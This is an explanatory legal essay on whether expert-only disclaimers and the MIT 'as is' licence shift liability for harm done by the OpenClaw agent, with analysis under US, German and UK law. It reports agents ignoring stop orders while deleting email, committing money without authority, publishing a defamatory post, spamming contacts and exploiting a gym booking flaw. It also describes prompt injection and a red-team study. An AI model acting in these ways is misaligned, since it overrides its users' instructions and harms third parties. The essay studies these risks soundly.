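# Expert-only disclaimers and liability for harm done by autonomous AI agents

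## Expert-only disclaimers and the case of OpenClaw

An expert-only disclaimer is a statement by the maker of a tool that only people with certain knowledge should use it. Some makers of AI agent tools now publish one. These tools let an AI model take actions, such as running commands, sending messages or spending money, with little or no approval at each step. Makers of open-source tools usually also license them "as is", which means they promise nothing about the tool's quality and accept no liability for damage. When an agent does harm, a court or regulator has to decide whether such notices shift liability away from the maker. This is harder to decide once many people without the stated knowledge are using the tool.

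Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, began OpenClaw as a weekend project in November 2025 and released the code for free. In late January 2026, a leading maintainer nicknamed Shadow, one of the people who review and publish changes to the code, posted a warning on the project's Discord server. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Agents Are Autonomously Building Their Own Social Network* (2026), Shadow wrote that anyone who could not understand how to run a command line (a text window for typing instructions to the computer) would find the project "far too dangerous" to use safely, and that the general public should not use it for the time being.

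The tool already had a large following. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* reported over 85,000 stars on the code-hosting site GitHub on 29 January, and IBTimes UK gave a figure of over 100,000 when it printed Shadow's warning. A star is a bookmark that GitHub account holders add to projects, so the counts show interest among developers and are poor evidence of use by lay people. But they make it hard for the maintainers to argue that they expected only a small circle of colleagues to use it. The count rose to about 388,000 by 26 August 2026, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it* (2026).

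### How the tool works

freeCodeCamp's *How to Build and Secure a Personal AI Agent with OpenClaw* explains that OpenClaw is a gateway, a program that runs constantly in the background on the user's own computer or a rented server. The user links it to messaging services they already have, such as WhatsApp, Telegram, Slack, Signal and iMessage, which are all listed in OpenClaw's README (the front page of the code). When a message comes in, the gateway passes it to a separate AI model. The model usually belongs to a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic and runs on that company's machines, but the user can choose a smaller one that runs at home.

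The model sends back either a reply or a request for an action, such as running a command or opening a file. The gateway carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then produces its next request. This repeats until the model makes no more requests. Suppose a user types "move my dentist appointment to Friday" into WhatsApp. The model may request a look at the calendar, then a search of the mailbox for the dentist's address, then an email to the dentist, who has never heard of OpenClaw. The gateway performs each action in turn, by default without asking the user's permission to run a command.

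Scientific American's *OpenClaw* reported that early users called the assistant "AI with hands". OpenClaw's maintainers write in their security documentation that the assistant can run any command on the machine, read and write files, use network services and, if given access to WhatsApp, message anyone. If the user lets it control a browser that is logged in to their accounts, the model can get into those accounts too. It can also set up scheduled jobs that keep running after the conversation ends. Much of this access is what makes the tool useful. Palo Alto Networks observed that it needs the user's passwords, browser history and files to function as designed.

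In a prompt injection attack, an outsider plants instructions in something the model will read, such as an email or a web page, so that the model follows them as if they came from the user. OpenClaw's maintainers state in the security documentation that nobody has solved this problem, and that it can happen even when only the user can message the agent.

Expertise only partly protects against that danger. An expert can limit the damage from a bad instruction by restricting what the agent can access, but the maintainers also write that no "perfectly secure" setup exists. Shadow's "safely" must therefore have meant "more safely", and some harm will come from installations set up exactly as the documentation recommends.

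### Where the project assigns the risk

OpenClaw's code is released under the MIT licence, a short standard text that many open-source projects use. Anyone may use, copy, change and sell the software if they keep the notice attached. The licence ends with an "as is" clause, under which the authors give no warranty and accept no liability for any claim. The wording is the same for a library that draws icons and an agent that can delete every email in a mailbox. It does not mention AI, danger or experts, and how far it is legally enforceable is a separate question.

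In the security documentation, the maintainers call OpenClaw "both a product and an experiment". They assume one trusted operator per installation and warn that if several people can message the same agent, each of them can steer everything it has permission to do. They also list prompt injection alone among the reports they usually close without action, unless the reporter also shows a way past another barrier, such as the login or the sandbox (a sealed-off area that limits what the agent can reach). This is guidance for security researchers and contains no legal terms, but it shows that the maintainers treat a model obeying a stranger's email as mostly the operator's problem. The word "product" may cause them some trouble, since an injured person could bring a product liability claim. A claimant's lawyer would certainly quote the word, though a court would be unlikely to decide the point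 on it.

Users are most likely to encounter the question of risk in the setup program. Before it configures anything, it shows a security notice and asks for a yes or no, with "no" as the default. A user who declines cannot continue. Someone who installs by script, without on-screen prompts, must add an "accept-risk" option to the command, or setup stops with an error.

### How the wording of the setup notice changed

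The maintainers added the notice in version 2026.1.15, before the project, previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot, was renamed OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. The code change was titled *feat: add security audit + onboarding checkpoint*. In this first version of the notice, they explained that agents can run commands, read and write files, and act through any tool the user switches on. They advised newcomers to start with the sandbox and the fewest permissions that would do the job. The notice ended with the question "I understand this is powerful and inherently risky. Continue?" A beginner reading it in mid-January would have understood that beginners were welcome if they took care.

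Within weeks, Clawdbot's *docs: clarify onboarding security warning* removed the advice to newcomers. It still uses the old name, so it probably dates from January. The maintainers now described the software as "a hobby project and still in beta", warned that a bad prompt could trick it into unsafe acts, and told people who were not comfortable with "basic security and access control" not to run it. They advised such people to ask someone experienced for help before enabling tools or exposing the agent to the internet. The closing question stayed the same. A copy of OpenClaw's setup code from after the renaming has the same text with only the name changed, so new users very likely saw it around the time of Shadow's message.

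Shadow's test was whether a user could run a command line, while the on-screen notice called for comfort with access control, which takes much longer to learn. A patient person can learn to run a command line in an afternoon, and anyone who followed the README's recommendation to do the setup in a terminal had already typed or pasted a command before reaching the notice. Unlike Shadow's message, the notice also let a non-expert go ahead with an experienced helper. A maker who later wants to say "this was for experts only" will have to explain which of these standards was the real one. The project also accepted a revision to the README that Patil (2026) made on 7 February, *docs: clarify onboarding instructions for beginners*.

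Around late February, the maintainers revised the notice again. OpenClaw's *docs: clarify personal-by-default onboarding security notice* raised the expected expertise from "basic security" to "security hardening", which means closing off all access a system does not need. It added that the tool was a personal agent for one trusted operator and was unsuited to isolating users who might attack each other. It also replaced the January question, so users now had to confirm they understood that the tool was "personal-by-default" and that shared use "requires lock-down". The notice above the question still described the danger, but the question no longer included the word "risky". The maintainers seem to have been worried about offices that share one agent, which is sensible. But the January question was better evidence that a particular user knowingly took on a danger, because someone who skips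 the notice and reads only the new question learns little beyond the need for care when sharing the agent.

Later changes concerned presentation. Clawspiral's *OpenClaw 2026.4.1-beta.1 Pre-Release* (2026) reported a yellow warning banner, section headings and checklists in April. OpenClaw's *v2026.8.1* release notes list a change to put the security guidance "in plain language", along with extensive work to make installation easier on ordinary computers and phones. Plain language is useful in a warning, but it is also how one writes for non-specialists. Meanwhile, the February description of a "hobby project" had become harder to defend, because OpenClaw's maintainers name a non-profit foundation as the developer in a later README and thank OpenAI, GitHub and NVIDIA as sponsors.

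The setup program accepted the user's answer without checking what they knew. According to OpenClaw's *Onboarding reference*, as it stood in July 2026, the program stores the time of the acknowledgement in a settings file on the user's own machine and does not ask again once that entry exists. So a user who accepted one version of the text may never see the next one, and a maker who needed proof of the acceptance would have to look for it on the claimant's computer. A relative, an IT department or a hosting business can also run the script with the "accept-risk" option, so the person who then uses the agent may never have seen any notice.

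### The legal rules that bear on a notice

Under contract law, the terms of a licence can bind a user who accepts them, but they generally bind nobody else. A warranty is a contractual promise about the quality of what the user gets. Many legal systems automatically add certain warranties to a sale unless the seller validly excludes them.

Liability for negligence does not depend on an agreement between the parties. A person who fails to take reasonable care, and so causes harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen, must compensate the victim if the law recognises that they owed the victim a duty of care. Most of the argument is about what reasonable care required. A clear warning can count towards reasonable care, and the victim's own carelessness can reduce the award or, in some places, defeat the claim.

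Under strict liability, a person can be liable for harm even if they took reasonable care. Someone who keeps a tiger must pay damages if it gets out and mauls a neighbour, however good the cage was. The neighbour still has to prove the injury and its cause. Because the rule is severe, courts and legislatures reserve it for particular activities and things.

Product liability makes suppliers of a defective product liable for the harm it causes, even to people who neither bought nor used it. A defect may be a flaw in a single copy, a design that makes every copy more dangerous than a reasonable alternative would have been, or a missing or inadequate warning. Whether the victim must also show carelessness depends on the country and the kind of defect. Whether software, and free software in particular, counts as a "product" also depends on the country.

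### Four uses of a disclaimer

A maker can use a disclaimer for four different purposes, and a disclaimer that achieves one may be useless for another.

The mildest disclaimer is a refusal of warranty, in which the maker declines to promise that the software works or suits any purpose. Contract and sales law decide whether the refusal is valid. A valid refusal protects the maker against a user's claim of a broken promise, but not against a claim of negligence, because a person who promises nothing can still owe others reasonable care.

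Excluding liability is much more ambitious, because the maker asks someone to give up in advance a claim that the law would otherwise allow. Courts and legislatures examine such terms more closely, especially when the other party is a consumer or the harm is bodily injury. Third parties, who neither used the tool nor accepted its terms, have not given up any claim.

A warning informs people of a danger without taking away any of their rights. Judges assess it under negligence and product liability law, asking whether it reached the person who needed it, in words that person could understand and early enough to act on, and whether the maker should have removed the danger instead of warning about it. A warning can also hurt the maker, because it is written evidence that the maker knew of the problem.

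Last, a notice can define the intended user, which is what makes a disclaimer "expert-only". This affects the standard for judging everything else. Nobody considers a scalpel defective just because it could cut a child, because scalpels are made for surgeons and surgeons are the people who get them. But the law also considers foreseeable use, which includes any misuse a maker should expect whatever the label says. A manufacturer that prints "for surgeons" on a box and then sells it in toy shops should still expect children to open it.

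A single page can serve several of these purposes. For a hands-on OpenClaw session at its GTC conference, NVIDIA issued a guide that supplies the software "as is", puts responsibility on the participant and lists dangers such as the agent deleting files without approval. The guide also advises participants to use a clean machine and never connect real accounts. A judge would have to consider these parts separately before deciding what legal effect each one had.

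The same goes for OpenClaw. The MIT licence excludes warranties and liability whether the user is an expert or a beginner. Shadow's message warned of danger and described the intended user, but it was a chat-room post, and nobody agreed to anything by reading it. The setup notice also warns of danger and describes the intended user, but it asks the user to answer yes as well. The legal effect of that answer is debatable. The name of the "accept-risk" option suggests that the maintainers treat it as acceptance of the risk, and many legal systems recognise assumption of risk as a defence against a claim by someone who knew of a danger and freely chose to face it. However, the on-screen text only asks users to confirm that they have understood something, and none of the January or February versions includes a waiver of claims. Even if the answer can be used against the user who gave it, the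 dentist was never asked the question.

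## Identify who was harmed and what was lost

An expert-only disclaimer is at most an arrangement between a maker and a user, so its effect depends on who is claiming. The kind of loss also matters, because negligence and product liability claims succeed much more easily for some kinds than for others.

Five incidents that came to light in 2026 cover much of the range of victims and losses, and at least four of them involved OpenClaw. The accounts come largely from people who ran the agents or were harmed by them, so a court might find different facts.

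### Losses to users

Summer Yue is a director at Meta who works on alignment, or making AI systems do what people intend. In February 2026 she gave the AI agent OpenClaw access to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she said so (Willison, 2026). This had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to compress the earlier conversation to fit the model's limited memory, and by her account this dropped the instruction not to act. The agent began deleting emails. Between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m. she ordered it to stop three times, but it kept going and she had to run to the computer. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* put the loss at hundreds of emails.

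Yue did not authorise the deletions; she had forbidden them. Her losses are less certain. TechCrunch's *A Meta AI security researcher said an OpenClaw agent ran amok* says its reporters could not independently verify what happened to the inbox. One note in her screenshots mentions moving mail to the trash, where Gmail normally keeps it for 30 days, so she may have recovered much of it.

A maker's lawyer would also cite Yue's remark that she had made a "rookie mistake". But Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, pointed out that the first sentence on OpenClaw's website began "Clears your inbox", so the maintainers could hardly argue that using the tool on a full inbox was unusual.

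Sebastian Heyneman lost money after he asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a Stanford paper on liability for agents, recounts the case from a March 2026 *New York Times* report. While Heyneman slept, the agent contacted people connected with the event, negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed to pay 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000) for a corporate sponsorship. When Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros and attended the conference, so he lost much less than the sponsorship price.

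The argument in Heyneman's case is about how much his request authorised. Yao accepts that Heyneman may have authorised broad outreach and that the usual legal language about authority could support either side, but argues that a general request for meetings should not authorise a five-figure commitment. Whether the businessman could have held Heyneman to the deal is a separate question about the user's own liability to others.

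### Losses to third parties

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he rejected a code change from an account called MJ Rathbun because the project requires a human to take part in new contributions. The AI agent behind the account then published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and gatekeeping.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh reprinted the operator's statement in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator had told the agent to find and fix bugs in scientific software, submit the fixes, respond to issues and blog often about the work. When the agent passed on a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went out, but left the agent running for six days afterwards.

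It remains unclear whether a person directed the attack. Willison noted that an operator can easily prompt a bot to behave like this while staying in full control. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the article without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator directed or approved it, and 5% that a human was posing as an AI. In the activity records Shambaugh compiled, the article appears eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of continuous work. That is good evidence of automation, although the operator could have sent an instruction at any time. Any claim against OpenClaw's maintainers would be much weaker if the tool had done what its user wanted.

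About a quarter of the online comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent. The news site Ars Technica then covered the affair and attributed quotations to him that he had never written. It later admitted that AI had fabricated them.

Chris Boyd, a software engineer in North Carolina, set up OpenClaw in late January to send him a daily news digest. He then gave it access to iMessage, Apple's messaging service. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI Agent Goes Rogue, Spamming OpenClaw User With 500 Messages* (2026), Boyd said that the agent sent him and his wife more than 500 messages and spammed random contacts. He had authorised the access but presumably not these messages. The cause is an open question. A bug in OpenClaw's messaging code would count against the maintainers much more than a badly worded instruction from Boyd would.

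The gym booking became public in August, when ABC News in Australia interviewed a man it called Andrew. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reported that he asked OpenClaw to book his morning classes, and the agent got around the gym's restrictions to reserve places months in advance. He then asked whether it could also move him up a waiting list. The booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent tried to cancel the first person's place on the list and succeeded, which moved Andrew from fourth to third. He asked the agent to put the person back, but it could not. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) called this Australia's first known autonomous AI hack.

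Many readers doubted the story because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products. ASD (2026), the Australian government's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, wrote that he had not explicitly approved the removal, but it relied on ABC's report. His request was also ambiguous, because nobody can move up a waiting list unless someone ahead leaves or drops back. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, told Information Age that the same thing could happen with any similar tool, and that the latest models from the top laboratories usually refuse such behaviour.

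The table sorts the victims by their relation to the tool and the kind of loss.

| Victim | Relation to the tool | What they lost | Kind of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summer Yue | User | Hundreds of emails, perhaps recoverable | Data |
| Sebastian Heyneman | User | Nearly 4,000 euros, after a commitment of 24,000 francs | Pure economic loss |
| Chris Boyd | User | Time and patience | Annoyance |
| Boyd's wife and contacts | Third parties | Time and patience | Annoyance |
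| Scott Shambaugh | Third party | Good name among readers of the article | Reputation |
| Displaced gym customer | Third party | A place on a waiting list | Pure economic loss, if any |
| Gym and its software supplier | Third parties | Any cost of correcting bookings and fixing the flaw | Pure economic loss |

### Whether a notice can affect a stranger's claim

OpenClaw's licence does not bind Shambaugh, because he neither used nor copied the code and so needed no permission. Two people cannot agree between themselves to cancel someone else's right to sue. A car dealer and a driver, for example, cannot agree that pedestrians have no claim. Being married to a user makes no difference, so the licence does not bind Boyd's wife any more than it binds the gym customer. There are narrow exceptions for claims that derive from the user's own. For instance, some courts allow a waiver signed by someone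 who later died to count against the family's claim for the death.

The maker has a better argument in negligence, where the duty is only to take reasonable care. Warning the person in charge of a dangerous thing is often a reasonable way to protect everyone else. A weedkiller manufacturer cannot warn every neighbour, so it prints on the can an instruction not to spray in wind. If a farmer ignores the instruction, the neighbour has a good claim against the farmer and a weaker one against the manufacturer, even though the neighbour never saw the can. OpenClaw's maintainers could similarly say that they took care to protect people like Shambaugh by restricting the tool to experts.

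A disclaimer can even prevent a duty of care from arising between parties who have no contract. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency lost money after relying on a bank's favourable reference for one of the agency's clients. The bank had given the reference "without responsibility". The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, accepted that a bank could owe a duty of care in such a situation but rejected the claim because of these words. Shambaugh's position is different because he relied on nothing that OpenClaw's maintainers told him, whereas the agency received the disclaimer with the reference and chose to rely on the reference anyway.

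The weedkiller argument is the strongest, and it treats the notice as evidence about the maker's care. How much that evidence counts depends on whether the notice would have made strangers safer, and in these incidents it probably would not have. Boyd is a software engineer, Andrew's employer sells AI products, and MJ Rathbun's operator ran the agent on a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts. All three would very likely have passed the command-line test that the maintainer Shadow set in January. The operator used their skill to keep personal data from leaking, which did not protect Shambaugh. An instruction to read anything the agent writes about a named person before it is published would have protected him better than a rule about who may install the software.

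Yao would give a general notice even less weight. In his proposal, a user's informed and specific waiver may support a defence against that user, but it does not excuse an agent that treats permission to send replies as permission to publish defamatory falsehoods about someone else. Yao would consider such a design defective unless the maker had built in detailed warnings, limited permissions or a fresh check before the agent published. He is proposing how courts should reason, and they may not adopt his approach. His proposal still leaves some room for warnings about the particular act.

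### Why these losses are hard to recover

Strangers who are not bound by the disclaimer still have to show a loss that the law compensates. Bodily injury is the simplest case. If a careless driver breaks a cyclist's leg, the cyclist can recover medical costs and lost wages, because the lost wages result from the injury. Much the same rule applies to property damage.

Courts treat pure economic loss differently from property damage. In *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1972), contractors digging up a road in England carelessly cut a power cable and shut down a nearby factory. The factory recovered compensation for the metal that spoiled in its furnace and for the profit it would have made on that metal. It could not recover the profit on four further batches that it had no power to melt, even though the contractors had been just as careless about those, because that loss did not follow from damage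 to its property.

Judges give two main reasons for the rule. The first is that one careless act can cost a huge number of people money, in amounts nobody could predict or insure. The second is that people who deal with each other can settle such risks by contract. The second reason is weak for the displaced gym customer, who had never dealt with OpenClaw's maintainers. But courts have generally applied the rule to strangers too, with exceptions mainly where the defendant took on some responsibility for the claimant's affairs, as an accountant or adviser does. The gym customer would struggle to fit one of these exceptions, and few people would hire a lawyer over a place on a waiting list anyway.

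Product liability does not usually help. It developed around exploding bottles and faulty cars, and in most places it covers only injury and damage to property other than the product itself, so Heyneman's 4,000 euros falls outside it.

Lost data is harder to classify. If Yue's emails count as property, their destruction is property damage and she can claim the losses that follow from it. Otherwise, she has only a pure economic loss. Courts disagree about whether data is property, although the European Union's new product liability rules expressly cover some destroyed data. Yue would also have to value her old emails, which is difficult because most of them were candidates for deletion.

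Defamation law covers harm to reputation and generally requires a false statement of fact. Calling someone prejudiced may count as opinion, so Shambaugh would do better to rely on what he called the article's "obvious factual hallucinations". The natural defendant is whoever published the article, which points to the operator, who is anonymous. The maintainers only supplied the software, and courts are wary of claimants who recast defamation as negligence to avoid the limits that protect speech.

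Annoyance alone rarely supports a negligence claim, so Boyd's contacts would probably need a statute against unwanted messages.

Laboratory work has found similar harms. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave OpenClaw agents email accounts and control of isolated machines, and had twenty researchers probe them for two weeks. The case studies include leaked private information, wasted computing resources and libel spread among agents. One agent disabled its own email program when asked to keep a secret. The agents could hardly have hurt anyone physically from isolated machines, so the study is not evidence that physical harm is unlikely. It does suggest that the losses in the press reports were not rare accidents.

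Even a claimant with the right kind of loss must usually prove carelessness. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo says American courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law if judges see AI as socially useful. Claimants would then have to show negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, while the standards for reasonable practice are still developing.

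A claim against OpenClaw's maintainers for any of these losses could therefore fail even if they had never published a disclaimer. Users, unlike strangers, might be able to sue for breach of contract, and contract law routinely compensates lost money. But an "as is" clause is meant to prevent such claims.

The legal position would change if an agent cancelled a stranger's hospital appointment and the stranger's illness got worse as a result. The patient would have suffered a bodily injury without having accepted any terms. The maintainers would then have to defend the care they took, and their written warning to beginners to stay away would be only part of that defence.

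## Check what the open-source licence can exclude

In March 2026 an OpenClaw user asked Peter Steinberger for a refund of tokens, the units of text that model companies charge for. The user had spent more than eight hours setting up the agent to work on confidential board documents, and more hours correcting its output. According to Claw Times, retelling a Business Insider story, the user complained of wrong figures, fabricated data, contradictions and faulty calculations. Steinberger posted the request on X and offered to refund the price of OpenClaw, which the user had got for free. When a commenter objected that many jurisdictions provide remedies for damage, he pointed to the licence terms. He also agreed with another commenter that the user's own agent had "very likely" written the request.

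This is a correct answer to a request for a refund, because a refund returns a price, and any money spent on tokens presumably went to a model company. Damages compensate for a loss, so a person can owe them without having been paid. Someone who lends a neighbour a ladder they know to be cracked, for example, can owe the hospital bill even if they lent it for free. The user's wasted hours are the kind of economic loss that is hard to recover anyway, but the commenter was right that the price does not decide whether damages are owed. The licence might decide that, if the law gives effect to its terms.

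### What the licence texts contain

The "as is" clause of OpenClaw's MIT licence is in capital letters and consists of two sentences.

The opening sentence disclaims all warranties, express or implied, and gives three examples. Merchantability means that a product is fit for its ordinary purpose. Fitness for a particular purpose means that it suits a purpose the seller knew the buyer had in mind. Noninfringement means that using it doesn't infringe anyone else's patents or copyrights. This sentence is the relevant one if the complaint about the board documents is only that OpenClaw is bad at accounts.

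The other sentence frees the authors from liability for any claim "of contract, tort or otherwise". Tort is the law of civil wrongs, including negligence, so the sentence would cover a maintainer who carelessly published an update that deleted users' files. It makes no exception for bodily injury, fraud or deliberate harm, and the licence contains no fallback in case a court finds the sentence too broad. It protects only "authors or copyright holders", so a host that charges to install an unmodified copy of OpenClaw gets no obvious benefit from it.

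Apache 2.0, another common open-source licence, is more carefully worded than the MIT licence. It excludes liability unless the law requires it, and gives deliberate and grossly negligent acts as examples of where the law might. Gross negligence is a much more serious failure of care than an ordinary slip. The licence also makes users solely responsible for deciding whether the software is appropriate for them, which comes closer to an acceptance of risk than anything in the MIT text. People who pass the software on may sell their own warranty or support, but they must then protect the original contributors from any resulting claims.

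GPLv3 disclaims warranties "to the extent permitted by applicable law" and places the entire risk of quality and performance on the user. It also directs courts that cannot enforce the disclaimers as written to apply the local law closest to an absolute waiver of civil liability.

The phrase "to the extent permitted" mostly helps the maker, though it reads like a concession to the user. Some courts strike down an overbroad term as a whole, and they have less reason to do so if the drafter has already left out whatever the law forbids. The phrase does not make an exclusion valid if the law forbids it.

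### American law

Article 2 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that nearly every US state has enacted, governs warranties for goods. A merchant who sells goods automatically promises that they are merchantable, but section 2-316 lets the seller exclude that promise. A written disclaimer of merchantability must use the word "merchantability" and be conspicuous, which probably explains the capital letters in the MIT licence. The words "as is" are usually enough by themselves.

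A specific statement about what the goods do is an express warranty, which is harder for a seller to disclaim. Under section 2-316, a general disclaimer has no effect where it cannot reasonably be reconciled with that warranty. OpenClaw's website once opened with "Clears your inbox", which might be an express warranty, although Summer Yue would have difficulty arguing that it was untrue.

The Code's implied warranties depend on a sale, which it defines as the passing of title for a price. American courts often treat software as goods, but nobody pays for OpenClaw. So unless a court applies the Code by analogy, the implied warranties probably never arise, and the MIT clause disclaims promises that the law would not have added. But a shop that sells a small computer with OpenClaw installed does make a sale, so it needs its own disclaimer.

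Where the Code does apply, section 2-719(3) lets a seller exclude consequential damages unless the exclusion is unconscionable, meaning so unfair that a court should refuse to enforce it. Consequential damages are losses that follow from a breach, such as medical bills after a faulty heater starts a fire. An exclusion is presumed unconscionable if it covers bodily injury caused by consumer goods, but not if it covers commercial losses, so a company with botched board papers would have to prove the unfairness itself.

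An injured person can get around the disclaimer with a product liability claim. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and lawyers, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts often follow but do not have to. Section 18 of its Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability provides that disclaimers and waivers do not block or reduce an otherwise valid product liability claim for harm to persons. The commentary explains that ordinary buyers lack the information and bargaining power to make a fair deal about their own injuries. It leaves open whether well-informed consumers with real bargaining power could give up such claims in return for some benefit. A person who accepts a standard licence on GitHub has not bargained over its terms, so a maker's argument that its expert users fit this description would be weak.

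Section 18 covers only harm to persons, not lost emails or money, and it applies only to those who sell or distribute new products commercially. The maintainers could argue that they give the software away and that code is not a product. The first argument would be less convincing now that the project has sponsors and a foundation than it was when Steinberger was working on it as a weekend project.

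An ordinary negligence claim is less predictable. Many states enforce a clear agreement to give up claims for ordinary carelessness, at least for voluntary activities such as skydiving. Some of those states' courts expect the agreement to mention negligence or use words that plainly mean it, and the MIT clause uses only the word "tort". Under section 195 of the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, no term can excuse harm caused intentionally or recklessly. Many states also don't allow a term to excuse gross negligence.

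### Whether a download is an agreement

A waiver binds only people who have agreed to it. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), users had downloaded a free program by clicking a button, and they would have seen the licence terms only if they had scrolled past it. The federal appeals court in New York held that these users had not agreed to the arbitration clause in the terms, because a reasonable person would not have known the terms were there.

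The setup notices that OpenClaw users accepted in January and February contained no waiver. The text that excludes liability is in the licence, a file among the project's code. Many of those users have probably never read it, since they could install OpenClaw by pasting a command into a terminal without opening the file.

The maintainers can reasonably reply that copying software requires the copyright holder's permission, which the licence grants, so a user should not be able to take the benefit and reject the conditions. In *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008), another federal appeals court held that the conditions of an open-source licence were enforceable even though the software was free. The defendant had copied model-railway software into a commercial product and ignored the conditions on copying, so the precedent is much more useful against a host that redistributes OpenClaw than against a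 person who only runs it. Even GPLv3 does not require anyone to accept the licence in order to run a program.

An American court would probably hold a professional developer to the MIT clause, since developers know what licence files contain. It might well hesitate to enforce the clause against a florist who followed a video tutorial.

### German law

German law restricts the MIT clause heavily, although it is lenient towards the clause's author. Under section 309, number 7, of the Civil Code, standard terms (terms that one side writes in advance for use in many contracts) cannot exclude liability for negligent injury to life, body or health, or for any other damage caused by gross negligence. Section 276 forbids anyone to exclude in advance liability for their own intentional acts. The clause is written to exclude liability in all of these cases.

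If a standard term excludes more liability than the law allows, a German court strikes out the exclusion and applies the ordinary statute, rather than narrowing the term to what would have been lawful. Adding "to the extent permitted by law" does not usually help against consumers, because German courts regard the phrase as unclear if the consumer has to work out what the law permits. Section 309 does not apply directly when the user is a business, but the courts reach much the same result through the general fairness test in section 307.

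The maintainers recover much of their lost protection under the ordinary statute. Under section 521, a giver is liable only for intent and gross negligence. Section 524 generally makes the giver liable for defects in the gift only if the giver fraudulently concealed them. In 1984, the Federal Court of Justice extended the lighter standard to tort claims connected with the gift, in a case about free potato pulp that a farmer had fed to his cattle. If a free software licence counts as a gift, a maintainer who makes an ordinary programming mistake is not liable to the user. A maintainer who knows that a release wipes mailboxes and leaves it up for a month may well have been grossly negligent.

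German lawyers commonly compare free licences to gifts, which carry a lighter standard of liability. The comparison is weaker when a company gives software away to win customers for something else. The lighter standard also applies only to claims by the person who received the gift, so the ordinary rules of negligence apply if the agent harms a stranger. Nor does it protect makers from claims under the European Union's product liability rules, which they cannot contract out of.

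### UK law

In Britain, the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 now mainly controls exclusions of liability between businesses, and the Consumer Rights Act 2015 controls those between a trader and a consumer. Under either Act, a business cannot exclude liability for death or personal injury caused by negligence. Exclusions for other losses must be reasonable under the 1977 Act and fair under the 2015 Act.

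Both statutes apply to notices as well as contract terms, so a maker gains little by arguing that the user never made a contract. Under both, agreeing to a notice or knowing of it does not by itself mean that a person has voluntarily accepted the risk. This weakens the position of any maker that relies on OpenClaw's "accept-risk" option, because a British court would want further evidence that the user understood the particular danger and chose to face it.

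A clear exclusion can still be very effective between companies. CMS Law-Now's *Clear exclusion of liability leads to reverse summary judgment* (2023) describes a claim for about $312.7 million over software for managing car dealerships. The contracts excluded liability for lost profit and wasted expenditure, and the High Court ruled for the supplier without a trial. The MIT clause is less likely to succeed, because the Court of Appeal held in *Stewart Gill v Horatio Myer* (1992) that a judge must assess whether the whole term is reasonable, including parts the defendant does not rely on. A sentence that excludes every claim is hard to defend under that test, and the more modest wording of Apache 2.0 or GPLv3 could be easier to defend.

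The maintainers could also argue that the 1977 Act exempts contracts so far as they create or transfer rights in copyright, and that an open-source licence is such a contract. The Act's wording gives this argument some support. But when an agent deletes a mailbox, the harm comes from its actions on the user's computer, which have little to do with the transfer of copyright.

A volunteer has a stronger defence, because both statutes regulate only people acting in the course of a business or trade. A hobbyist who publishes code at weekends is probably outside them. A court would then ask only whether the user had accepted the clause, or at least had fair notice of it, and whether its words covered the claim. The protection gets weaker as a project gains sponsors and staff, because a non-profit organisation can also carry on a business. Consumer rights to digital content of satisfactory quality,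 however, generally apply only if somebody has paid, so giving OpenClaw away does protect its maintainers from a complaint that it merely works badly.

### What courts have said about open-source developers

No court seems to have ruled yet on the licence of an AI agent tool. The closest cases concern cryptocurrency, and only one of them deals with an "as is" clause.

Tulip Trading, a company associated with the computer scientist Craig Wright, claimed to own bitcoin worth about $4 billion. It said hackers had taken the private keys, the secret codes needed to move the bitcoin. It sued the developers who maintain the bitcoin software, asking the High Court in London to make them write a patch that would restore its control. Because the developers lived abroad, the court first had to decide whether the claim had a realistic prospect of success. Some of the developers relied on the MIT licence,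 which contains the same clause that OpenClaw uses.

In *Tulip Trading Limited v Bitcoin Association for BSVA & Ors* (2022), Mrs Justice Falk rejected the claim without needing the licence clause. She reasoned that the loss was purely economic, that the developers had done nothing to cause the theft, and that a duty to rescue anyone who lost a key would be owed to an unlimited number of people. She then considered the clause. The developers' lawyer, citing *Hedley Byrne*, argued that it showed the developers had never taken on any responsibility towards bitcoin owners. He did not present it as a contract term that barred the claim.

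Falk accepted that the disclaimer was relevant to whether a duty of care existed, but she would not have decided the case on it at that early stage. It was unclear to her that a reasonable reader would take the clause to mean that the network's controllers accepted no responsibility for any aspect of its operation. A similar doubt arises with OpenClaw. Most readers would understand "as is" as a comment on the quality of the code they are downloading, and might not expect it to cover a later decision by the maintainers to switch off a safety check in an automatic update. Falk also thought it arguable that developers who change software must take reasonable care not to harm its users, for example by compromising security.

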